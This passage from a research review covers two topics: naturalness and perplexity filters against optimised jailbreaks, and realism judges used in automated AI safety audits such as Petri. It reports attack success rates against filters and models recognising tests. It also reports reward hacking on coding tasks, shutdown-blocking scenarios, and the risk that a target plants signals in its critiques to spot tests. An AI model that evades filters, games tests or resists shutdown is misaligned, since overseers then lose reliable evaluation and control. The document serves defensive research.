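| Music model | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
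| Maximum likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Harmony reward with KL penalty | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| The same with a discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

But neither project shows that a discriminator makes fixed rules unnecessary. VARL kept a weak KL penalty for stories because training was unstable without it, and the music model kept a KL penalty throughout. Wu and colleagues also used hand-written penalties for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord. When they removed all four, the model learned to produce invalid sequences that scored well, even with the discriminator in place. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of the damage.

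### Training a filter against an attack optimiser

None of these projects trained a filter for a chatbot, but their failures suggest how training one could go wrong. If attacks succeed less often as joint training continues, the filter may have improved, or the attacker may have collapsed onto one trick or stopped receiving a useful signal. A developer can check whether the filter has improved by freezing it and running new attacks against it from scratch, preferably with a different optimiser. Training against several attackers at once would make it less likely that they all collapse onto the same trick.

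Older examples probably matter more for a filter than they did for ColdGANs, because anybody can submit a two-year-old attack to a deployed filter. In GAN training, the discriminator's forgetting does harm only if the generator returns to an old exploit by itself.

The attacker's reward could follow VARL's formula, with the attack's success replacing the correctness check. The attacker would then get no reward for harmless text that passes the filter or for successful attacks that the filter easily detects. The feature map transfers less well. Damani and colleagues can safely hide a story's exact wording from the discriminator because they don't mind if it differs from human wording, but an attacker could exploit any feature that a filter doesn't use.

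The more important difference is which network the developer keeps. VARL succeeds if the discriminator can no longer tell the model's correct outputs from human ones, which would make it useless as a filter. Rules that restrain the discriminator, such as the 80% limit, help VARL reach that point. A filter's developer could still use a restrained discriminator to give the attacker a signal it can learn from, while training a separate, unrestrained filter on everything the attacker produces.

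Many attack optimisers also have no weights to train. GCG starts a new search for each prompt, so it cannot collapse or forget as a generator does, although every run may still find similar strings. It also largely avoids the sampling problem, because it can use the filter's derivatives to suggest token swaps and then test them directly. A filter that would give a trained generator no signal might therefore still guide GCG's search.

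A bug fix can pass its tests and still look human, but an attacker's texts may never be able to match ordinary text because they also have to work. The filter can therefore stay ahead in principle. But if it is far ahead, a trained attacker gets only tiny updates, as in the four-draft example, and the developer learns little about what a better attacker could do.

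## Can learned realism judges keep automated safety tests close to real use?

In automated safety tests, a model may also recognise text written by an optimiser, but here that model is the one being tested. In Anthropic's Petri, one language model (the auditor) receives a short instruction, such as to find out whether another model (the target) cheats on coding tasks. The auditor writes a system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up the output of any software tools the target tries to use. If one approach fails, the auditor can usually go back and try another. A third model then scores the transcript for bad behaviour.

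The auditor searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour, and its text tends to look artificial. Unlike a GCG suffix, the text is fluent, so a perplexity limit would accept it. Its artificial details include things like a company called Acme Corp, a budget of exactly $100,000 or a codebase with no clutter. No simple rule covers all of these, so developers ask another language model whether the text looks like real use.

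Most of these judges are prompted rather than trained for the task. The developer gives the judge instructions and a transcript but does not fit it to labelled pairs of tests and real conversations, so no natural sample defines p and no set of audits defines q. The judge's standard of realism comes from its general training and the developer's instructions. It can therefore assess a new scenario without new data, but nobody knows exactly what its score measures.

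### A judge that can demand a rewrite

In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic introduced the classifier mentioned earlier, which checks every turn and has implausible text rewritten before the target receives it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, whose *Approvals* describes how the check works now. The judge scores the proposed text from 0 to 1, given the conversation so far, the target's tools and the auditor's instruction. By default, it rejects anything below 0.6 and explains what gave the test away. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the text goes through. Unless the operator chooses another model, the auditor's own model acts as the judge, so it may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to introduce.

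In Anthropic's tests, the classifier reduced Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the auditor's instructions by hand, for example by adding specific names and background, reduced them by 21.7%, and doing both reduced them by 47.3%. This is close to the roughly 51% expected if the two effects were independent, so the methods seem to fix mostly different problems.

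These figures count only suspicions that the target put into words. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to have fallen too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The changes also made several models less likely to take drastic action that nobody had requested. The transcripts suggested that this happened because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, and some targets missed them.

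### Realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on the target's remarks. A judge compares one audit transcript with one real transcript, and the realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 0% means the judge is always right, and guessing would give 50%. The win rate is roughly one minus AUROC, so a rate of 10% means the judge orders 90% of the pairs correctly.

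The main experiment used five coding tasks. The auditor prompted the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct program could pass. Changing that test anyway is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts came from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

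Ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 cheats about as often whether or not it suspects a test, but there were only 50 audits per condition, and the judge still ordered two thirds of the pairs correctly. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in.

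Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to block the shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it to 19.3%. The subject was partly responsible, since real transcripts involving harmful requests also consistently lost to ordinary ones when the judge compared them. A judge with this bias will mark down any dangerous scenario, however realistic its materials are. Models under test may have the same bias, though Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, mentioned being tested in only about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests.

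### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

Researchers have also trained models to write more lifelike user messages. They had a language model write short descriptions of the opening messages of real conversations in WildChat. They then trained base models, which predict text but have not learned to act as assistants, to reproduce each message from its description. A language-model judge was much less able to distinguish these models' messages from real ones than it was with messages from an ordinary chat model.

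In the next step, Petri's auditor could call such a generator during audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This generator had learned from examples in its prompt, without further training. The win rate of the audits' opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, close to what guessing would give. The win rate of whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's explanations suggest why. The share that mentioned unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but the judge still often cited the harmful subject matter and the overly neat story. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it also cited harm but hardly ever neatness. Neatness therefore seems to distinguish tests from real conversations, while the judge seems biased towards treating harmful subject matter as a sign of a test. People in a crisis rarely escalate in orderly steps, and polishing a test's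 messages one at a time can't fix a sequence that is too orderly.

The same researchers briefly tried training a generator and a discriminator together. Unlike the prompted judges, this discriminator learned from labelled examples of real and generated messages. The generator's reward was the log probability that the discriminator assigned to a message being real. Training was unstable and never converged. This is weak evidence against the approach, because both models were small, the program updated both on every batch without pausing as VARL does when its discriminator gets too far ahead, and the researchers gave up quickly. They stopped because their other generators worked well enough and single messages were not the main problem.

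### Revising each message against a critic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge to improve text as well as to reject it. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target model explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and the resulting versions were then compared in a knockout tournament.

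| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Revising one draft repeatedly helped far more than choosing among several. Sixteen rounds of revision raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34% on a smaller set of scenarios, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts hardly raised it. Revision can remove a flaw identified in a critique, but a fresh draft may well have the same flaw.

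Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran coding audits with the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so its system prompt and tool definitions were genuine. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining this setup with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for all five targets tested.

The main drawback is that the audits drift away from their purpose. Another judge rated how faithfully each audit followed its instruction, and the ratings fell for every target. GPT-5.5's fell the most, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's critiques caused this drop, since the ratings recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific goal of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Win rates also rose among the audits that stayed close to their instructions,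 so drift does not explain the increase.

Revision also changed how the targets behaved. In one scenario, the target was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made this explicit and had the user ask bluntly for a drug, and every target refused. In the revised audit for Sonnet 4.6, the system prompt resembled ordinary shop software, and the customer wanted sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of sellers and refused only on the next turn. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused in their own revised audits.

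Across all the scenarios, the score for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had been a response to crude pressure that the revisions removed. These results are hard to interpret because the revisions changed the requests as well as how realistic they looked. Sonnet 4.6 may have been less likely to identify the scenario as a test, or it may be worse at recognising harm when nobody states it.

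### How reliable is the win rate?

The order of the two transcripts can strongly affect a judge's choice. In an experiment with ten Petri transcripts and ten real ones, Sonnet 4.5 picked the Petri transcript as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when that transcript came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders, but this removes only part of the problem. Suppose a judge always prefers the second transcript in 40% of pairs and correctly recognises the audit in the other 60%. The audit wins 40% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first. Its balanced win rate is therefore 20%, even though the judge recognises it whenever position doesn't determine the choice. Position bias pushes the win rate towards 50%, which makes poor audits look better than they are.

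The same judges also rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10. Every audit had a lower average rating than every real transcript, which would predict a win rate of 0%. In balanced pairs, the actual win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Comparing the two methods this way is a little unfair, because averaging three ratings removes random errors that remain in a single paired judgment. Kissane and colleagues also found that, when rating transcripts separately, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

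Still, a 40% win rate from a weak judge is poor evidence that an audit would fool a stronger model. The researchers who measured the position bias also built audits from real system prompts and codebases, as Kissane and colleagues had done. In a pilot run of 50 pairs, Opus 4.5 never picked the audit. Those audits involved shutdown and tampering with oversight, so Opus 4.5 may have recognised them by their subject.

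Win rates can also be inconsistent. Ahlqvist and colleagues had auditors re-create 50 real coding tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target. Ordinary Petri won 15.8% of pairs against the real transcripts, and the version with real agent software won 13.6%. Yet the judge preferred the version with real software 59.2% of the time when comparing the two directly. Realism may have several parts, such as the user's manner and the tool output, in which case no single number can rank every transcript.

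### More realism, or a more favourable judge?

Critique refinement optimises text against a judge's judgements, and enough optimisation against any frozen score tends to exploit its errors. The risk is greater here because copies of one model write the critiques, choose the drafts and judge the final transcripts. The win rate might have risen even if the audits had only come to match that model's preferences better.

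Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on the coding audits by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Critique refinement still raised the win rate in both cases, so the gain was not specific to one model. But two language models may share errors, much as Binoculars failed on text that researchers had optimised only against Fast-DetectGPT.

One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts for signs that the target suspected a test, in nearly all cases without knowing which method had produced them. The refined audit scored lower for suspicion than the ordinary one in 31 of 52 comparisons and higher in four. These counts assume that targets showed no suspicion in transcripts that no automated judge had flagged. The ratings also cover only what the targets wrote, and no person judged whether the audits themselves looked real.

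If the aim is to keep Sonnet 4.6 from noticing a test, the text only has to seem realistic to Sonnet 4.6, even if a person would find it odd. But the target can suspect a test without saying so. It could even deliberately use its critiques to plant a signal that would help it recognise tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such reasoning, but they did not investigate the risk.

Their experiments also measured a simpler kind of inflation. An auditor with a larger budget tried several versions of each conversation, and the researchers picked the version with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions scored 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them but 17.6% on new ones. For Opus 4.8, the score fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below an ordinary audit's. Anyone who selects audits by win rate therefore needs to measure the result on new comparisons.

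### Coding sessions that passed for real

The UK government's AI Security Institute has come much closer to parity, but only on ordinary tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, collected their staff's Claude Code sessions and had a language model summarise the tasks. They then ran those tasks in a simulated environment that imitated Claude Code's system prompt and tools. The models performed near chance when asked which of two transcripts came from a test. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which is a realism win rate of 38%.

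The realism came mainly from copying a real product in detail, not from rewrites prompted by a judge. In the tests that mattered most, where the scenario gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model could tell the audits from real sessions more easily, often because the stakes were so high. The near-chance result therefore shows only that the simulated environment was convincing.

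It may not hold for newer models either. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' re-creations of real coding tasks, neither real agent software nor critique refinement alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Their test was probably harder, because each audit competed with the real transcript of the same task. Better recognition by newer models may therefore explain only part of the difference.

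Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut a real, public coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering towards a situation such as a locked file that the target needs to edit. These audits had a win rate of 0.42, and the real sessions they came from had 0.43 against the same comparison set. Audits that the auditor built from scratch had 0.29. Measuring the real sessions too is useful because it shows what win rate a perfect imitation would get with this judge and set of transcripts.

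The result covers only ten real sessions, and it makes the auditor look better than it is. The transcripts included the genuine opening, which can hide a few artificial turns, much as a long ordinary prompt hides a strange suffix from a plain perplexity filter. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in win rate was between sessions, so the continuation itself had little influence. The test would be stricter if the judge compared only the new turns with what really happened next.

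Such comparisons could also provide the labelled pairs that prompted judges lack. The real session and the auditor's version begin identically, so a trained classifier could tell them apart only by what follows. The auditor would have to continue some sessions without steering them towards trouble. Otherwise the classifier would probably learn to recognise the trouble instead of the artificial writing.

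## Does making optimised text look natural make it less dangerous?

A naturalness requirement could reduce the danger of optimised text in three ways. It might make harmful text harder to find, so that an attacker needs more resources or gives up. It might also make the text that a search finds less effective, or easier for a person or another filter to judge. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a search might take ten times as long and still find a text that works every time. Similarly, a person might understand a readable text easily and still mistake it for an ordinary request.

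### Perplexity from pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how a naturalness rule affects the effort an attack takes and how well it works, because they ran the same attacks with and without one. The rule is part of their threat model, which states what an attacker may do and what counts as success. The attacker sends one message to a chatbot with a cautious system prompt, and the message must stay below a perplexity limit.

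The perplexity comes from counts, not from a neural network. Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = count of "a b" ÷ count of a

They add one to every pair's count, so a pair that never occurs in the sample still gets a small probability. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

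PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

Every window in the message must score below 38,276. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in 1,000 and a pair missing from the sample has a probability of one in 10 million. A window with five ordinary pairs and two missing ones scores about 13,900 and passes, but a window with four ordinary pairs and three missing ones scores about 51,800 and fails.

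Boreiko and colleagues chose the limit so that 99.9% of windows from held-out text would pass, and about the same share of ordinary instructions from another collection passed. This limit is so loose that text just meeting it is slightly less predictable, pair by pair, than if each of the tokeniser's 32,000 tokens were equally likely. Random strings still fail because most of their token pairs never occur in the sample, which pushes their scores into the millions.

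The 99.9% figure applies to mostly English text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests, the rule rejected 69% in Finnish, 52% in Czech and 38% in French, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. They consider this reasonable for a mostly English sample, but an operator with Finnish users could not use the rule as it stands.

They also report how much computation each attack needs, but set no cap on it. They estimate that running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, so processing 100 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 trillion operations. The total includes any helper models but not the work of creating prompts that were prepared earlier, so an attack that copies a known jailbreak counts as zero operations.

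### Success before and after adaptation

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten chat models, using 300 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, BEAST, AutoDAN-HGA, PRS (a random search for a suffix) and PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the request). They first applied the rule to the attacks' finished texts, then adapted each attack to satisfy the rule while searching. The table gives average success rates across the ten models.

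| Attack | No rule | Rule applied to finished texts | Attack adapted to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG in the middle column, but its figures for the ten models average 1%.)

The plausibility rule stopped nearly all the gibberish from attacks that ignored it. When the attacks took the rule into account, they regained most of their success. Boreiko and colleagues think that Jain and colleagues' failure to adapt GCG in 2023 created a false sense of security.

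The loss of effectiveness varied by model. Adapting PRS to the rule lowered its success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.1, the unadapted attack already used mostly common pairs of tokens, so the rule barely restricted it. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's safety training may have included gibberish attacks. With 300 requests, differences of one or two points on a single model are probably noise.

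The adapted text was still not natural. In their example, the suffix consists mostly of common English words in no sensible order. The median perplexity of PRS's prompts, measured by Llama 2 7B over eight-token windows, fell from 784,487 to 56,338, which is still very high. The experiment shows that a loose rule barely reduces a good attack's success rate, but a strict one could reduce it much more. With a limit that only 95% of benign text passes, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, though Boreiko and colleagues doubt that operators could accept so many false alarms. The learned limit in Wang and colleagues' experiment also cut success rates sharply, but the attacks had not been redesigned for it.

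The attacks designed to produce readable text had the lowest success rates, but the five attacks differ in many other ways, so fluency may not be the reason. AutoDAN-HGA produces readable prompts, and its success rate was close to that of GCG, which produces unreadable ones. PRS surrounds its suffix with a handwritten template, so its large lead can't be credited to gibberish alone. All ten models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

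### Cost, and the case for counting pairs

Boreiko and colleagues measured how different naturalness rules affect the effort an attack takes. They ran the PRS attack on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, setting each rule to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions.

| Rule | Success rate | Median operations | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 times |
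| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 itself | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 times |

So a naturalness requirement makes harmful text harder to find, but the increase seems more modest in absolute terms. On a processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the three medians would be about one and a half, two and ten minutes.

Boreiko and colleagues prefer the rule based on token pairs partly because it makes results comparable across models. The rule needs only a lookup table, while a neural score requires running a model on every candidate. Neural networks also have adversarial examples, which a search could exploit. With the token-pair rule, an engineer can see which pairs raised a score and where they usually occur. On Llama 2 7B, for example, adapted GCG relied unusually heavily on pairs from Reddit.

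They also argue that the extra effort needed to attack a neural score is misleading. A researcher with a fixed budget may stop before the search succeeds and report that the model is robust, when it is just as vulnerable and the search only takes longer. The equal success rates support this, though with 50 requests each, either rate could easily be off by ten points.

This argument is good for measurement but weaker for defence. Somebody comparing models wants cheap attacks that reveal every weakness. A chatbot's operator wants attacks to be expensive, and a sevenfold increase in cost may deter some attackers. The operator would still need to know that this protection comes from the attacker's computing costs and will shrink as computation gets cheaper.

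### The evil twins

In Boreiko and colleagues' experiments, it is hard to tell whether an adapted attack failed because no natural text would have worked or because the search didn't find it. An earlier, harmless experiment separates these two explanations better. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 responses from the chat model Vicuna 7B to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then searched for a different prompt that would make the same responses probable. They measured the mismatch between the two prompts' responses by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the prompts have exactly the same effect.

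The replacements were usually garbled, which is why they are called "evil twins". For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a mismatch of 3.7. When GPT-4 was given the same responses and asked to guess the prompt, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a mismatch of 19.4. The garbled version is closer partly because it keeps the number two, as the Hungarian word "két", which GPT-4's guess leaves out.

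Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty, which made the search favour prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. The resulting prompts were easier to read, but on 70% of the instructions they reproduced the original's effect less well than the prompts found without the penalty. They still beat GPT-4's guess on 81% of the instructions, so the penalty reduced the benefit of searching without removing it.

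Banning odd characters by removing the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that don't appear in English text made no significant difference to the match. Requiring probable wording did make the match worse.

The experiment shows that natural prompts can work as well as garbled ones, because the original instruction is itself a natural prompt with a mismatch of zero. A perfect natural answer therefore existed every time, but the penalty made good prompts harder to find, and the search missed it. The trade-off that Cardoso and colleagues describe between readability and strength of activation is open to the same doubt, because it is based on what a search found in limited time, which may not be the best that readable text could do.

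Nobody knows in advance whether a natural text will get a model to comply with a harmful request, but people have written many jailbreaks that do. More natural wording may also have made some models behave worse in Ahlqvist and colleagues' revised safety tests.

### Easy to read, easy to overlook

Natural text is easier to judge because a moderator can consider what the writer wants and what an answer would make possible, which nobody can do with a string of code fragments and foreign syllables. But the strangeness of such a string is itself a warning. An optimiser removes that warning when it is required to produce natural text, so the moderator has no particular reason to examine the text closely.

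Making the suffix readable has especially little benefit in suffix attacks. The harmful request is often written in plain words next to the suffix, so a reader can already tell what the attacker wants.

Text that people write by hand is natural by definition, and it can do harm. A con artist's email and a persuasive request for dangerous instructions both belong to the distribution that a naturalness filter learns to accept. Making the filter more accurate doesn't help, because even a perfect one would accept the con artist's email and reject a harmless evil twin. Such a filter is built to accept natural text, so in this sense Alon and Kamfonas's classifier was working correctly when it missed every handwritten jailbreak in its test set.

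*Breaking the Assumptions* shows that fluent jailbreak prompts can succeed undetected, but how often they succeed depends on the model. It tested 100 such prompts, mostly collected from forums, code repositories and research papers, on six open-weight models. Four models refused all of them, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The perplexity detector mentioned earlier ran on these prompts and flagged none of the 3,000 records. Those records count each of 600 conversations five times, once for every threshold, so the 346 successes amount to about 69 conversations. The sample is smaller than the record count suggests, but zero detections is still a clear result.

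### Filters on meaning and on outputs

A filter on meaning checks whether a request is harmful, whatever its style, and a filter on outputs checks the model's answer for harm. Both are separate layers from a naturalness filter because they use different evidence and can catch harmful text even when it is fluent.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested meaning filters at both stages, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching subjects. The table shows results for Llama Guard, the classifier of unsafe content, protecting the chat model Mistral 7B. Among the attacks, TAP resembles PAIR, while DrAttack and CodeChameleon disguise the user's request.

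| Attack | Succeeded with no filter | Passed the input check | Passed the output check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 13% | 31% | 8% |
| PAIR | 94% | 13% | 24% | 9% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 98% | 33% | 19% | 13% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 42% | 69% | 26% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 57% | 26% | 20% |

An attack can pass both checks and still fail, because a refusal also passes the output check. PRS did best in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, both with and without a naturalness rule, but Llama Guard caught essentially all of it. The attacks that passed most often hid their meaning, and Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks without this kind of disguise are easy to defeat.

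If that is right, requiring text to look natural could even make the remaining attacks harder to judge. The requirement discourages attacks that add a strange suffix to a plain request, which a meaning filter handles well, and leaves fluent disguises, which the filter handles less well. None of these experiments tested whether attackers would switch to fluent disguises.

The output check helped most clearly against CodeChameleon, where it cut the share of attacks that passed from 57% to 20%. It has an advantage over any input filter because the attacker wants the harmful answer to appear in the output. *Breaking the Assumptions* does not test output filters, but it used Llama Guard 3 to decide which responses were harmful. An operator running the same classifier with the same instructions on the outputs would therefore have blocked nearly every response that the study counted as a success.

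Xin and colleagues' main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, is less reassuring than it sounds because one of the six filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless request. Llama Guard's results are more meaningful, since it caught 96% of plainly worded harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a judge, let fewer attacks through but flagged 14% of the harmless requests. The mistakes tended to involve sensitive subjects, such as a question about the history of bomb technology.

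Meaning filters are classifiers too, so an optimiser can target them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested suffixes optimised against LLaMA Guard and report that the suffixes lowered its recall.

The problem is harder when no single message is harmful. In another test, *Breaking the Assumptions* spread each harmful goal over four polite messages. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average across the six models, and DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, gave harmful answers in 76% of conversations. A monitor kept a running sum of each message's harmfulness, using the same CUSUM test that Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied to entropy. It raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the other conversations, so its alarms did not help identify successful attacks. Half of the scores came from a simple keyword counter, and the paper does not report results for the two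 halves separately, so a monitor that used only a language model might have done better.

### Putting the layers together

How much a naturalness filter adds to a meaning filter depends on how the operator combines them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's two-stage system blocks a prompt only if both the naturalness layer and the guard flag it, so the naturalness layer saves money but catches nothing that the guard alone would miss. Alshaalan and Rodrigues advise against using their detector as the only basis for a decision.

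The operator could instead block a prompt if either layer flags it. This can only raise recall, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose a guard catches 85% of attacks and flags 1% of honest prompts, and a statistic catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of honest prompts. If their errors are independent, the combination catches 97% of attacks but flags about 21% of honest prompts, which is too many for almost any chatbot. A loose rule such as Boreiko and colleagues' would work better here. It flags about 0.1% of English instructions, so adding it blocks very few extra honest prompts, and it still stops nearly all gibberish from attackers who have not adapted.

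Xin and colleagues did not include a naturalness filter, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only attacks with optimised suffixes. We therefore still have to rely on arithmetic and guesswork to estimate the gain from blocking text that either signal flags, over a realistic mixture of handwritten and optimised attacks.

### The case for requiring naturalness anyway

Defenders of the requirement can reply that a filter can be useful without stopping every attack. A simple rule that cuts an attack's success rate from 89% to zero until somebody redesigns the attack still stops the many attackers who will only copy a string from a website or run public code with its default settings.

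The requirement also rules out an enormous number of possible texts. If natural wording leaves around 50 plausible choices for each token, about 10³⁴ of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens remain, or one in 10⁵⁶. An optimiser that relied on nonsensical strings loses nearly all of its search space.

But 10³⁴ is still far more strings than any program could check, and the danger depends on how many of them work and how easily a search can find them. The evil twins show that working texts can exist in the natural region while a search misses them, which helps a defender only until someone develops a better search.

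Computation time also matters less when an attacker can reuse the result. Cardoso and colleagues remark that a successful jailbreak can justify hours of computation because it works in many contexts, while a prompt that explains one internal direction has to be quick to find. A ten-minute search is trivial if the resulting text serves thousands of users, though it would be a real obstacle if every request needed its own search.

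Requiring optimised text to look natural probably helps operators most when their models already refuse natural jailbreaks. An attacker facing Granite 4.1 could get harmful answers from more than half of the prompts in a public collection without using an optimiser, so making optimisation harder would protect that model very little. If a model refused the whole collection, the attacker would have to search for something new or draw the model in over several messages. A naturalness rule would make only the search harder.
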